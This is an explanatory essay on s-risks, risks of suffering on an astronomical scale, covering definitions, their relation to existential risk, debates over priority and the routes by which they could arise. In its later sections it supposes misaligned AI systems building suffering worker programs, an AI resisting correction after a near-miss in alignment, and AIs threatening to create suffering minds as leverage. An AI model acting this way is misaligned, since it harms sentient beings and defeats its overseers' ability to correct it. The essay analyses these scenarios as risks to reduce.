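# S-risks: the idea of risks of astronomical suffering

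## What an s-risk is and how it relates to existential risk

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in Earth's history. Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017), a talk given at an effective altruism conference, illustrates the idea with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is an upload, a human mind running on a small computer, whose job is to manage her owner's smart home. When she refuses, an operator speeds up time for her, so that she lives through many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He bears her no malice and only wants her to comply. Daniel points out that one such prisoner is not an s-risk, but the same treatment of an enormous population of uploads would be.

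The story presupposes artificial sentience, the capacity of a computer-based mind to have experiences, including suffering. Daniel held that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for this in principle, but Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, calls the position philosophically controversial. Many other scenarios involve misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a system might create suffering minds because they were useful to it. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives an example that needs neither AI nor artificial sentience, the spread of wild animals to other planets. Much of the writing on s-risks comes from people who hold suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, but one can accept the concept without sharing those views.

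The scale of s-risks comes from estimates of how many minds the future could hold. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a published figure of 10^25 minds (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) around a single star, and the possibility that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. The first figure can be derived from numbers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Computers built with advanced nanotechnology might draw enough power from one star for 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10^17, so the computers could run the equivalent of 10^25 brains. Both inputs are assumptions, and the nanotechnology does not exist, but the possible scale would be vast even if the inputs were far too high. If one in a billion of the minds around one star lived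 in misery, there would be 10^16 of them, over a million times the number of people alive today. If the estimate of 10^25 were a thousand times too high, there would still be more than a thousand times as many miserable minds as people alive today.

### From existential risk to suffering risk

The concept of s-risks grew out of that of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classified risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global (all of humankind). Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare, which can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, a recession in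 one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement as well as death, but his scale had no category for outcomes worse than terminal ones.

In 2013 Bostrom redrew it with more steps and added two bracketed labels at the outer edges: "(cosmic)" beyond the widest scope and "(hellish)" beyond the greatest severity. He explained in a note that a risk of cosmic scope would destroy the potential for intelligent or self-aware beings to arise anywhere in the part of the universe that events on Earth can still affect. Hellish severity covers conditions that some theories of value rank as far worse than death, such as horrible incurable diseases. He did not explore either possibility further.

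In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik argued that settling space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. His scenarios included wild animals carried to other planets, simulations full of sentient creatures, and "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that resemble the pain processes in brains closely enough to suffer. Some later writers date the essay to 2013, but according to its header, Tomasik first wrote it in December 2011, made major updates until October 2013 and last revised it in July 2019.

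David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made s-risks a named category in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) and argued for making them a priority. They credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term and mention that Bostrom had used another, "hyper-existential catastrophe". They objected that "existential risk" lumps together events that lead to vast suffering and events that lead to extinction. The Center, a research group, was then called the Foundational Research Institute. Daniel spoke for it in 2017, and Sotala and Gloor wrote their paper there.

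The two 2017 texts filled the column that Bostrom had left empty. Daniel put s-risks in the far corner of the grid, where scope and severity are both the largest possible. He compared their severity to that of factory farming, which killed about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to figures DiGiovanni cites. Sotala and Gloor drew a smaller grid and filled in a column headed "hellish". The entry for a single person is extended torture followed by death, and the entry for everyone is a "global hellscape". They defend the column with the familiar thought that some fates are worse than death. In one study they cite, most of the severely ill hospital patients surveyed judged incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed to be worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor concede that such answers are predictions about conditions people may never have experienced,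 but add that some people in countries with voluntary euthanasia do choose to die.

The analogy between a patient and a civilisation fits only some s-risks. Bostrom's grid classifies risks by how badly each member of a group fares, whereas an s-risk is defined by the total amount of suffering. A future in which almost everyone lived well could still contain an astronomical amount of suffering, and it would not fit naturally anywhere on the grid.

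### Two definitions

Two nearly identical definitions from 2017, one by Daniel and the other by Sotala and Gloor, describe an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic or astronomical scale, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". This threshold is absolute. The Center on Long-Term Risk article now uses a relative one. By this definition, the risk of an event is an s-risk if the event would cause a "cosmically significant" amount of suffering, meaning an amount that matters when set against all the suffering one should expect in the future. Althaus and Gloor count only "action-relevant" suffering towards the expectation, because the suffering that people can influence may turn out to be tiny compared with the suffering they cannot.

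The article almost certainly did not use the relative wording in 2016. A bibliography's entry for it, Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, includes an older abstract with "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the current page has "cosmically significant amounts of suffering". Baumann's FAQ opens with the relative definition, quoted from the article, but a later answer still gives the absolute one. Daniel's page also begins with the relative definition, but the talk printed beneath it uses the absolute one. Most likely, Althaus and Gloor began with the absolute threshold and the Center replaced it in 2019 or soon after. The article's header dates the last edit to August 2019, but the text uses a name that the Center took only in 2020, so the header doesn't reliably show when the wording changed. DiGiovanni quotes the relative wording and dates it 2016,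 which adds to the confusion.

The two definitions can disagree about the same event. Suppose an event would create 10^25 severely suffering beings, and that this far exceeds the Earth's total so far. Its risk is an s-risk by the absolute definition, whatever else the future contains. Now suppose a forecaster sees a one per cent chance of a future with 10^32 equally wretched beings, whose fate people today could influence, and otherwise expects no suffering. The expected number is 0.01 × 10^32, or 10^30. The event would add one hundred-thousandth to that, which is hard to call significant, so its risk is not an s-risk by the relative definition. The reverse can also happen. Suppose humanity were sure to stay on Earth and future suffering looked likely to be slight. An event that doubled that suffering would still fall far short of the past total, but it would meet the relative definition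 if read literally, though such a reading fits poorly with the word "cosmically".

The absolute threshold is stable, but nobody can state it as a number without first deciding how much wild and farmed animals have suffered. It is also very low for a populous future, since a settled galaxy could exceed it even if nearly everyone there flourished. The relative definition covers only events that would noticeably change the overall amount of suffering, which makes it useful to people deciding where to put their effort. But it makes classification depend on a forecast of overall suffering, so two people who agree on every detail of an event may disagree about whether it is an s-risk. A probability for "s-risks" therefore means little unless the person giving it specifies the definition.

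### Which s-risks are existential risks

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of suffering outcome, and a single future may belong to more than one. Althaus and Gloor give an example that tests these categories well, in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones.

| Outcome | Condition | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some point in time, a fraction of the population suffers so badly that the total overwhelms all suffering in the Earth's history | Yes, if the unhappy beings suffer severely and enough of them live at once |
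| Net suffering | At some point in time, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness | Only if the unhappy beings live in a period with fewer happy ones |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Among all the people who will ever live, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness | No: happy beings outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one |

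Althaus and Gloor classify the example as an s-risk but not an existential risk. A rough calculus used by Sotala and Gloor shows why. It counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and non-existence as 0. The example then totals 10^35 − 10^25, which is 99.99999999 per cent of what the happy lives alone would contribute, while an empty universe scores zero. If the 10^25 unhappy lives had been happy too, the total would have been higher by 2 × 10^25, or about one part in five billion. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge this loss in a note, but regard it as forgone potential only in a rather weak sense.

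Bostrom's 2013 article gives a test for how much loss is enough. One of its four classes of existential risk is "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but, irreversibly, achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved. A loss of one part in five billion is far too small to qualify. But Bostrom accepts that applying the test requires a value judgement, and a different judgement can reverse the result. It depends on a person's exchange rate, which is how much happiness that person thinks is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Anyone who thinks that one of these unhappy lives outweighs more than ten billion happy ones will judge the value of the whole future to be negative, and may well call that future ruined. Baumann goes further and argues that if humanity's "potential" means its potential for a future without severe suffering,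 every s-risk is an existential risk by definition.

Many extinction risks are not s-risks. If an asteroid killed everyone next year, the dying might suffer terribly, but a lifeless solar system would contain no further suffering. Bostrom counts premature extinction as an existential catastrophe even if some theory of value would rate it as relatively benign, so the asteroid meets his definition regardless of one's views on suffering. Extinction caused by a misaligned AI may also be an s-risk, because the AI could outlast humanity and fill other star systems with suffering minds. Baumann gives uncontrolled AI as an example of both risks, an empty universe as an example of an existential risk alone, and suffering subroutines as an example of an s-risk alone, since a thriving civilisation might find them useful.

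Daniel's talk, by contrast, presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, and as the worst members of it. In a passage updated in June 2019, he adds that some s-risks fall outside the class if humanity's full potential could itself include astronomical suffering. His example is a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If lives are spread evenly, Sotala and Gloor's calculus gives this universe a value of 3/4 − 1/4, or half that of a universe that is happy throughout. The loss is enormous, but half is not a small part of the possible value, so by this measure even Daniel's universe might not be a flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense. It would also not be worse than extinction. Pan-generational net suffering, where the sum over all lives is negative, would be worse than extinction, and s-risks of this kind are also existential risks if a good future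 was possible.

MichaelA (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, writes that people sometimes mistakenly present one of these concepts as lying wholly inside another. Some of the difficulty comes from the older concept, existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds its meaning not completely clear and discusses whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value. The choice matters for s-risks because an event that left a flourishing future possible but made a hellish one much more likely would destroy a great deal of expected value, but perhaps no potential.

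## The case for giving s-risks priority, and the case against

Most people who work on humanity's long-term future try to prevent extinction. In their 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor object that survival does not imply utopia. They compare work against extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A tiny share of the tickets would count as utopia on almost any moral outlook. Other good ones contain vast happiness and some serious suffering, like Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose joy depends on the misery of one child. The worst contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets but does little to change the futures they represent. Althaus and Gloor conclude that people who weigh suffering heavily should focus on improving the quality of those futures.

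### When survival is worth promoting

Whether the lottery is worth entering at all depends on a person's forecast and on that person's exchange rate. Let H be the happiness and S the suffering to expect if humanity survives, and let k be the exchange rate, in units of happiness per unit of suffering. The future is then worth H − kS. If extinction is worth zero, survival is worth promoting only if

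H/S > k

Suppose the future will hold 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering (H/S = 100), and let k be the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. Someone with k = 10 values the future at 100 − 10 = +90 per unit of suffering, and so thinks survival is worth promoting. Someone with k = 1,000 values it at 100 − 1,000 = −900. They disagree about whether humanity's survival would be good even though they agree on every fact about the future.

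The ratio is also in dispute. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, privately put it at a million to one. At that ratio, even k = 1,000 favours survival. Althaus and Gloor think the figure is far too high, because nobody has the enormous amount of evidence such an extreme forecast would need. They accept that the ratio is above one, and plausibly well above. Their estimate assumes a scale on which the most extreme happiness and the most extreme suffering count equally. Without such a scale, the ratio is meaningless, since anyone could double it by doubling the size of a unit of suffering.

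The expected ratio of happiness to suffering can be favourable even when most possible futures are bad. Imagine a 98 per cent chance of a future with one unit of happiness and two of suffering, and a 2 per cent chance of one with 5,000 units of happiness and two of suffering. The expected ratio is about 50 to 1, so a person with k = 10 should promote survival, even though the future will probably contain more suffering than happiness. Althaus and Gloor believe the real distribution is roughly like this, with most of the expected happiness in a few unlikely futures.

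The formula scores extinction as zero, which may be badly wrong. Wild animals might outlive humanity, and so might a misaligned AI that creates suffering minds. The formula should compare the future with humanity to whatever would take its place. Suppose H is still 100 and S is still 1, but extinction would leave no happiness and 0.95 units of suffering. With k = 1,000, survival still scores −900, but extinction now scores −950, so someone who rejected survival when extinction scored zero should now favour it. The relevant amount of suffering is how much humanity's survival would add, and survival could even reduce the total.

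Some people accept no exchange rate between happiness and suffering. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding distinguish negative utilitarianism, which in its strong form is concerned only with minimising suffering, from views that also give happiness some role. For a strong negative utilitarian, k is in effect infinite. In a critique by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, Aaron Bergman holds that happiness can make up for some suffering, but that no amount of it could justify a week of the worst conceivable torture.

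Bergman disputes an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argues that people sensibly accept a one-in-100-million risk of a senseless death for a modest benefit. If 100 million people each take that gamble, about one of them dies and the rest gain a little, so enough small gains seem able to justify a death and, by extension, any harm. Bergman replies that the argument doesn't extend to torture, because death removes something good whereas torture is itself suffering. One objection is that everyday activities also carry a small risk of agony. A drive to the cinema can end in a burning car, yet few people think it irrational to go. Bergman relies on what a perfectly informed and self-interested being would choose, which nobody can observe.

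Someone whose estimates pass the test H/S > k might still give s-risks priority, because the test determines only whether survival is good, not where additional effort does the most good. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. One project would raise that chance by one percentage point, and another would cut expected suffering by a tenth. If H = 100, S = 1 and k = 10, the first project is worth 0.01 × 90, or 0.9, and the second 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. If k = 50, the future is still clearly good, at +50, but the first project is worth 0.5 and the second 4. A person can therefore welcome humanity's survival and still have much more reason to work on reducing suffering, provided the two projects are about equally feasible.

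### Neglect, moral uncertainty and cooperation

Althaus and Gloor give psychological reasons why so few people act on the argument for prioritising s-risks, even if it is sound. Optimism bias leads people to overestimate the chance of good events, and wishful thinking makes welcome scenarios seem likelier than they are. People find it demoralising to think about vast suffering every day and inspiring to work for utopia. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families, whereas the victims of an s-risk may be small or strange minds that arouse little empathy.

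All this helps to explain why s-risks are neglected, but it is weaker evidence that optimists are mistaken. Baumann (2020) points out that people are also prone to pessimism bias, and that the overall direction of the error is unclear.

Althaus and Gloor also offer reasons for people who do not hold suffering-focused views to care about s-risks, one of which is moral uncertainty. In a "moral parliament", a person imagines that every moral view sends delegates in proportion to how plausible that person finds it. Someone who gives suffering-focused ethics a 20 per cent chance of being right would allot it a fifth of the seats, and those delegates would demand some work on s-risks. Althaus and Gloor accept that moral uncertainty also gives people who care mostly about suffering a reason to welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

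Their other reason is cooperation. Althaus and Gloor oppose obstructing work against extinction, even for a person with k = 1,000, who might seem to have grounds for it. They want people who worry about s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future, and to complement their work by attending to what could go wrong. Both camps stand to gain from this because both face competitors who don't care about the long term. Their projects often coincide, as with efforts to make the world more stable. Disaster shelters are a harder case because, although they might help humanity survive, the society that rebuilt afterwards could have worse values and fiercer arms races than the present one.

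### The premises of *Avoiding the Worst*

The fullest statement of the case is Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst: How to Prevent a Moral Catastrophe* (2022), a book written mainly for effective altruists who already give priority to the long-term future. Baumann argues for priority in Part II, which has a chapter on each of three premises (the importance of the long-term future, of suffering and of worst cases) and a fourth on cognitive biases. The 2020 article had examined the same premises and the main objections to each.

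The long-term premise is that a being's welfare matters equally whenever it lives, and that future beings will probably far outnumber those alive now. The most interesting objection is that if the future contains a vast number of independent decision-makers, each has only a minute share of influence over it, which might exactly cancel the enormous stakes. Baumann replies that people today are better placed to shape the future than their successors, because they can influence later generations who cannot influence them in return, and because today's population is a bottleneck through which any later interstellar civilisation must pass. He grants that prediction is very hard, and suggests aiming to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now.

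People can accept the premise about suffering on moral or on factual grounds. Someone with a low exchange rate who expects a catastrophe may reach the same priorities as someone with a high rate who expects the future to go fairly well. Baumann acknowledges that many people try to do good, that few want to cause harm for its own sake, and that better technology may let people get what they want without making anyone suffer. But he also points to the growth of factory farming as a reason for pessimism. He calls the suffering focus "at least a plausible moral and empirical view", which is a modest claim given how much the argument depends on this premise.

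To argue for focusing on worst cases, Baumann adapts a model with three futures: one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one in which an s-risk comes true. If today's level is 1 unit and the worst future would contain a million times as much, then even at a probability of one in a thousand the worst future adds 1,000 units to expected suffering, while the middle future adds at most 1. A focus on worst cases then seems hard to avoid, unless they are extremely unlikely or nobody can do anything about them.

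Biases could distort judgement in either direction. Baumann mentions proportion dominance, the tendency to find it more worthwhile to help ten people out of ten than ten out of a hundred. It makes reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 feel better than reducing it from 100 to 90, though the reductions are equal, and so unfairly biases people against worst-case work. The illusion of control, which may lead people to overestimate their influence on distant events, has the opposite effect, as does treating a plausible story about the future as certain. Baumann endorses moderate versions of all three premises and a moderate priority for s-risks. He does not think work on s-risks is orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

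Mat Rozas, in *Review of the book* (2023), calls *Avoiding the Worst* groundbreaking and agrees with most of it. One of his three objections is that its definition of an s-risk is too restrictive, because it would have excluded the rise of industrial animal farming. He would count any future with "substantial amounts of suffering". That definition would cover much more of what people already work on, but it would lose the contrast in scale that the worst-case premise depends on.

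Rozas also objects to counting total suffering. Suppose people settle the universe and everyone's life is wonderful apart from a few minutes of very mild discomfort. With enough people, the total would be astronomical, and Rozas says Baumann would have to call this a serious s-risk. But the definition in Baumann's book, as Knutsson quotes it, specifies severe suffering, so the example fails. A better test is a mostly happy future with a tiny minority in agony, like Althaus and Gloor's. In that case, the priority of s-risks again depends on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

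The last objection is that giving s-risks priority is fanatical. If only expected value matters, a bad enough outcome deserves priority however small its probability, as long as it isn't zero. Most people find this very hard to accept, and Rozas attributes the view to Baumann. But he reports that Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no less than 0.001, and people routinely insure against less likely dangers. In an interview with Sentientism, Baumann denied that s-risks are a "Pascal's mugging", a case in which someone extracts a sacrifice by naming a huge stake with a negligible probability. He said factory farming already shows a similar dynamic. The objection would hold if the true probability were many orders of magnitude lower, or if one person's efforts could change it only negligibly.

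### The value of preventing extinction

Classical utilitarians reject the suffering premise because they count happiness and suffering of equal intensity equally. For them k = 1, and any ratio above one makes survival good. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies would forgo more than 10^14 potential lives, even if all future people were biological humans. Yet it concludes that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about one per cent of the total, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth such a delay. If those lives would be mostly happy, few other projects are as important as preventing extinction.

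*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) argues that, all things considered, reducing the risk of extinction does more good than harm in expectation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss adding up the welfare of the humans and animals now on Earth and extrapolating, but they don't rely on this approach because the result is unclear and powerful future agents could reshape the world. Their central argument is that our descendants will probably value at least some of the things we value, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. Agents who can get what they want should therefore produce more good than bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that if humanity went extinct, another civilisation or an uncontrolled AI might take its place and could do worse, and that much of the work against extinction also promotes peace and coordination.

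This argument is strong, but it is weakest when applied to suffering that nobody wants. Farmed chickens suffer because people want cheap meat and tolerate the suffering involved in producing it. Suppose that a future civilisation spends 1 per cent of its resources on creating happiness and 10 per cent on industry that causes suffering as a side effect. Suppose also that a unit of resources produces a thousand times as much feeling when someone deliberately optimises it for that purpose. Happiness then comes to 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, and suffering to 0.1, a ratio of 100 to 1. A classical utilitarian is right to be pleased with this outcome, though someone with k = 1,000 is right to be appalled. If malicious agents also spent 0.01 per cent of the resources on deliberate suffering, with the same efficiency, they would double the total suffering and halve the ratio.

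In his reply, *A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"*, DiGiovanni disputes both the moral premises and the forecasts. He argues that the expected value is not robustly positive, meaning that reasonable changes to the assumptions can stop it being positive, and that reducing s-risks or otherwise changing the course of the future is more promising. Pilz and colleagues recommend his critique in their own, which they wrote for a contest that required entrants to attack a claim whether or not they agreed with it. They too suggest that humanity might take wild animals to other planets. But the contributor who made their case about extinction concluded the opposite, reasoning that extreme futures dominate the calculation and that an AI that deliberately maximises something good is likelier than one that deliberately maximises something bad. This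 concession is significant because the contributor's task was to argue against that view, although it still assumes an exchange rate that is not very high.

Some people whose main concern is not suffering also support work to improve the future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that focusing exclusively on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. If many futures lie in between, changing the values, institutions and distribution of power that may become locked in over the coming century could matter as well. This weakens the case for working only on survival, but it does not favour s-risks in particular, since it also supports making good futures better.

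Other philosophers argue that humanity's existence has a value of its own, beyond the welfare of future people. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes recent arguments for this view. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to prevent extinction that H and S don't include, but must still decide how much suffering that reason could justify.

### Imposing risks without consent

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Simon Knutsson (2025) sets aside utilitarian calculations and asks when one person may expose another to danger. It seems right for a driver to slightly endanger pedestrians while rushing a badly injured passenger to hospital to save them from chronic pain, but not to do so to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the second kind of gain a pure benefit, meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. He thinks it is especially hard to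 justify exposing people to a risk of extreme harm if they have not consented and the pure benefit goes to someone else.

Knutsson finds all these features in plans to settle space and fill it with happy beings. Future people cannot consent, and the harm could exceed anything possible today. He denies that each of them would at least get a chance of a wonderful life in return, because a hellish future and a flourishing one would contain different individuals. The victims of the first would never have had a chance of the happiness in the second. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least not increase it. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, but says that the argument is not merely an application of that doubt.

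The obvious objection is that extinction would also kill everyone now alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the 7.6 billion people alive when it appeared, not the happy people who might exist later. On that count, lowering the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten thousand would prevent 760,000 premature deaths in expectation. Saving those people is not a pure benefit in Knutsson's sense, because it averts something terrible, so it is much more like the drive to hospital than the joyride. The living also have not consented to die for the sake of people who do not yet exist.

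Knutsson anticipates part of this. He holds that an extinction that kills ten billion people is worse than a disaster that kills ten million because more people die, and that the end of the species adds no separate moral concern. Efforts to prevent extinction may also save fewer lives than the same effort elsewhere. And he sees something selfish in a group that secures its own survival by exposing later generations to great harm.

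These replies limit the objection but don't defeat it. Once living people are among the beneficiaries, Knutsson can no longer appeal to pure benefit alone, and must weigh the deaths averted against the added risk to later generations, much as the driver must. It is also doubtful that saving a life imposes a risk on the saved person's descendants. A doctor who cures a young patient makes it possible for descendants to exist who may suffer terribly, but few people would accuse the doctor of endangering them. Knutsson acknowledges that saving lives enables later harm in this way. If that counted heavily against preventing extinction, it would also count against much ordinary medicine and against having children.

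His argument is stronger against expansion into space than against human survival. Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war protects billions of living people and does not commit anyone to settling other star systems. A programme to create trillions of new beings has no such justification, so the appeal to consent and pure benefit applies to it almost fully. The lottery comparison hides this difference because each ticket combines humanity's survival with whatever its descendants later choose to build.

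## How likely s-risks are

People who argue for work on s-risks disagree about how likely these risks are. Sotala and Gloor say s-risks are comparable in probability to extinction. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni, writing later for the same research group, thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

The three texts are partly about different outcomes. DiGiovanni's comparison covers only the worst s-risks and uses the relative definition, whereas the 2017 texts use the absolute threshold, which a populous future could easily cross. Someone would agree with all three texts if they put the probability of extinction, mostly through AI, at 10 per cent, astronomical suffering of any kind at 8 per cent, and a future consisting mostly of misery at 0.5 per cent.

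Daniel also argued that s-risks need no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect, so anyone who fears extinction from AI but not s-risks bears the burden of proof. This argument is too quick, because an AI that kills everyone causes an s-risk only if it then creates minds that suffer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and that half of such AIs would go on to cause astronomical suffering, which makes a 5 per cent chance of both. For s-risks to be as likely as extinction, the other 5 per cent would have to come from futures in which humanity survives, so about one in eighteen of those futures would have to lead to astronomical suffering. If the true share is higher, s-risks are more likely than extinction. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018), Sotala said that some of his colleagues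 leaned towards thinking s-risks more likely, but that the answer depends on many assumptions.

### What each route requires

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible causes into three types. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of someone pursuing a goal efficiently, when they either don't care about the suffering this causes or won't give up efficiency to avoid it. An agential s-risk arises when someone causes harm on purpose. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses and warns that most s-risks may be ones nobody has imagined, just as nobody in the Middle Ages could have anticipated the atomic bomb.

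In one incidental scenario, an AI with no concern for suffering builds enormous numbers of worker robots or programs. Sotala and Gloor reason that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to make a worker avoid damage and mistakes. The workers might also have little happiness. On one psychological theory, joy encourages play, which builds an individual's skills, friendships and strength, and an AI running a command economy might have no use for workers with more of these than their jobs require. Even a superintelligence that valued happiness and opposed suffering might use suffering workers if designing painless ones would delay the settlement of space and so prevent a vast number of happy lives.

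This route requires that programs can suffer, that suffering is useful or at least hard to remove, and that nobody stops the AI from acquiring resources on a cosmic scale. The usefulness of suffering is especially doubtful. Evolution could only modify existing nervous systems, whereas an engineer can start afresh. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala mentioned pain asymbolia, a condition that can follow a brain injury, in which people still recognise pain but do not mind it. Pain can therefore occur without suffering, though a signal that nobody minds may not guide behaviour as well. The likelihood also depends heavily on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering might create it whatever it built.

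An AI or a future civilisation might also create minds to study them. DiGiovanni points out that many kinds of civilisation would want detailed simulations because they would give better forecasts, and that the same detail could make the simulated beings sentient. To predict what aliens might be like, for example, a civilisation could simulate how life evolves elsewhere, and the simulation could contain countless generations of hunted and starving animals. Bostrom calls harm to simulated minds "mindcrime". Games are another possible source, since players today kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, and sentient opponents could greatly outnumber the players. All this assumes that people or AIs would want simulations detailed enough to contain sentient beings. A coarser model may be enough for many purposes, just as forecasters predict the weather without tracking every molecule of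 air.

Spreading wildlife to other planets could cause astronomical suffering even if machines can't be conscious. If settlers filled new planets with animals, the hunger, disease and predation found throughout Earth's history would recur on each one. Baumann classes this as an incidental s-risk because people would cause it. It would happen only if people travelled between stars, wanted wild nature there and failed to relieve the animals' suffering. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to create biological life may be fairly weak in the long run, but many people value undisturbed nature for its own sake.

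An AI that gets human values almost right could be worse than one that gets them completely wrong. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI whose goals involve reducing suffering may need only one error to pursue it instead. DiGiovanni cites a low-stakes case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce them. An AI might also learn the wrong values from history. Sotala and Gloor recall that some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave weight to such values might rank them above relief from pain. Such a near miss would become an s-risk only if developers solved most of the alignment problem, failed at one crucial part, and did not notice until the AI could resist correction. OpenAI's bug shows that such errors happen,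 but developers can retrain a model that is still in the laboratory.

Agential s-risks may begin with sadism, which is rare but correlates with narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. People who enjoy cruelty may therefore also be unusually inclined to seek power and good at getting it. Many people who are not sadists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. For either attitude to cause an s-risk, someone who holds it must gain lasting control of technology that can create vast numbers of minds or keep victims alive indefinitely. This could happen without a dictator. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy to rule as they please. If only one in a million of the eight billion people alive used theirs for torture, there would be 8,000 such places.

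A powerful AI that does not care about suffering could also threaten to create suffering minds unless another powerful AI that does care gives way. A successful threat need not be carried out, so the worst outcome requires bargaining to fail and the threatener to follow through. Both sides would then be worse off than if they had made a deal, which gives capable agents a strong reason to avoid this outcome. DiGiovanni replies that the known causes of war between rational people would also apply to AIs. Daniel considers conflict and accident much more plausible than evil intent, which he thinks accounts for only a tiny part of the danger.

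Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. DiGiovanni is less sure, because billions of planets in the Milky Way may be able to support life, and those planets could have animals even though we see no civilisations. If such animals exist, they are already suffering, and it is uncertain whether a future civilisation would help them.

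### Risk factors

Since any single scenario is so speculative, Baumann also looked for conditions that would make many of them likelier or more severe. His article for the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* page lists four:

- advanced technology, especially the means to settle space
- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, competition or indifference
- weak protection against people or AIs that want to do harm
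- factions with sharply opposed values

Baumann guesses that a world with all four risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For instance, a fair political compromise might secure measures against suffering that take few resources, even if few people cared about it. He also suggests that strong military defences could be dangerous, because nobody could then deter a ruler from cruelty at home by threatening to attack.

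Knutsson highlights a more basic factor, the capacity to create new beings in vast numbers. If the number of beings were fixed, their lives could be long and horrible, but the total misery would be relatively limited. Worker programs, simulations and newly settled planets all depend on some form of this capacity, so if it never develops, most of the ways s-risks could come about are ruled out. Knutsson also proposes several "risks from philosophy", ideas that might make s-risks more likely, such as the view that adding happy lives is important even if it means more extreme suffering.

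### Combining the routes

In their Center on Long-Term Risk article, Althaus and Gloor accept that each scenario may be improbable, but argue that the chance of at least one coming true may be fairly high. A powerful AI without compassion would need only one profitable use for suffering minds to cause suffering on this scale. They cite research on the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, though it can't be.

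How much this argument proves depends on how the routes are related. If ten independent routes have a 1 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 per cent

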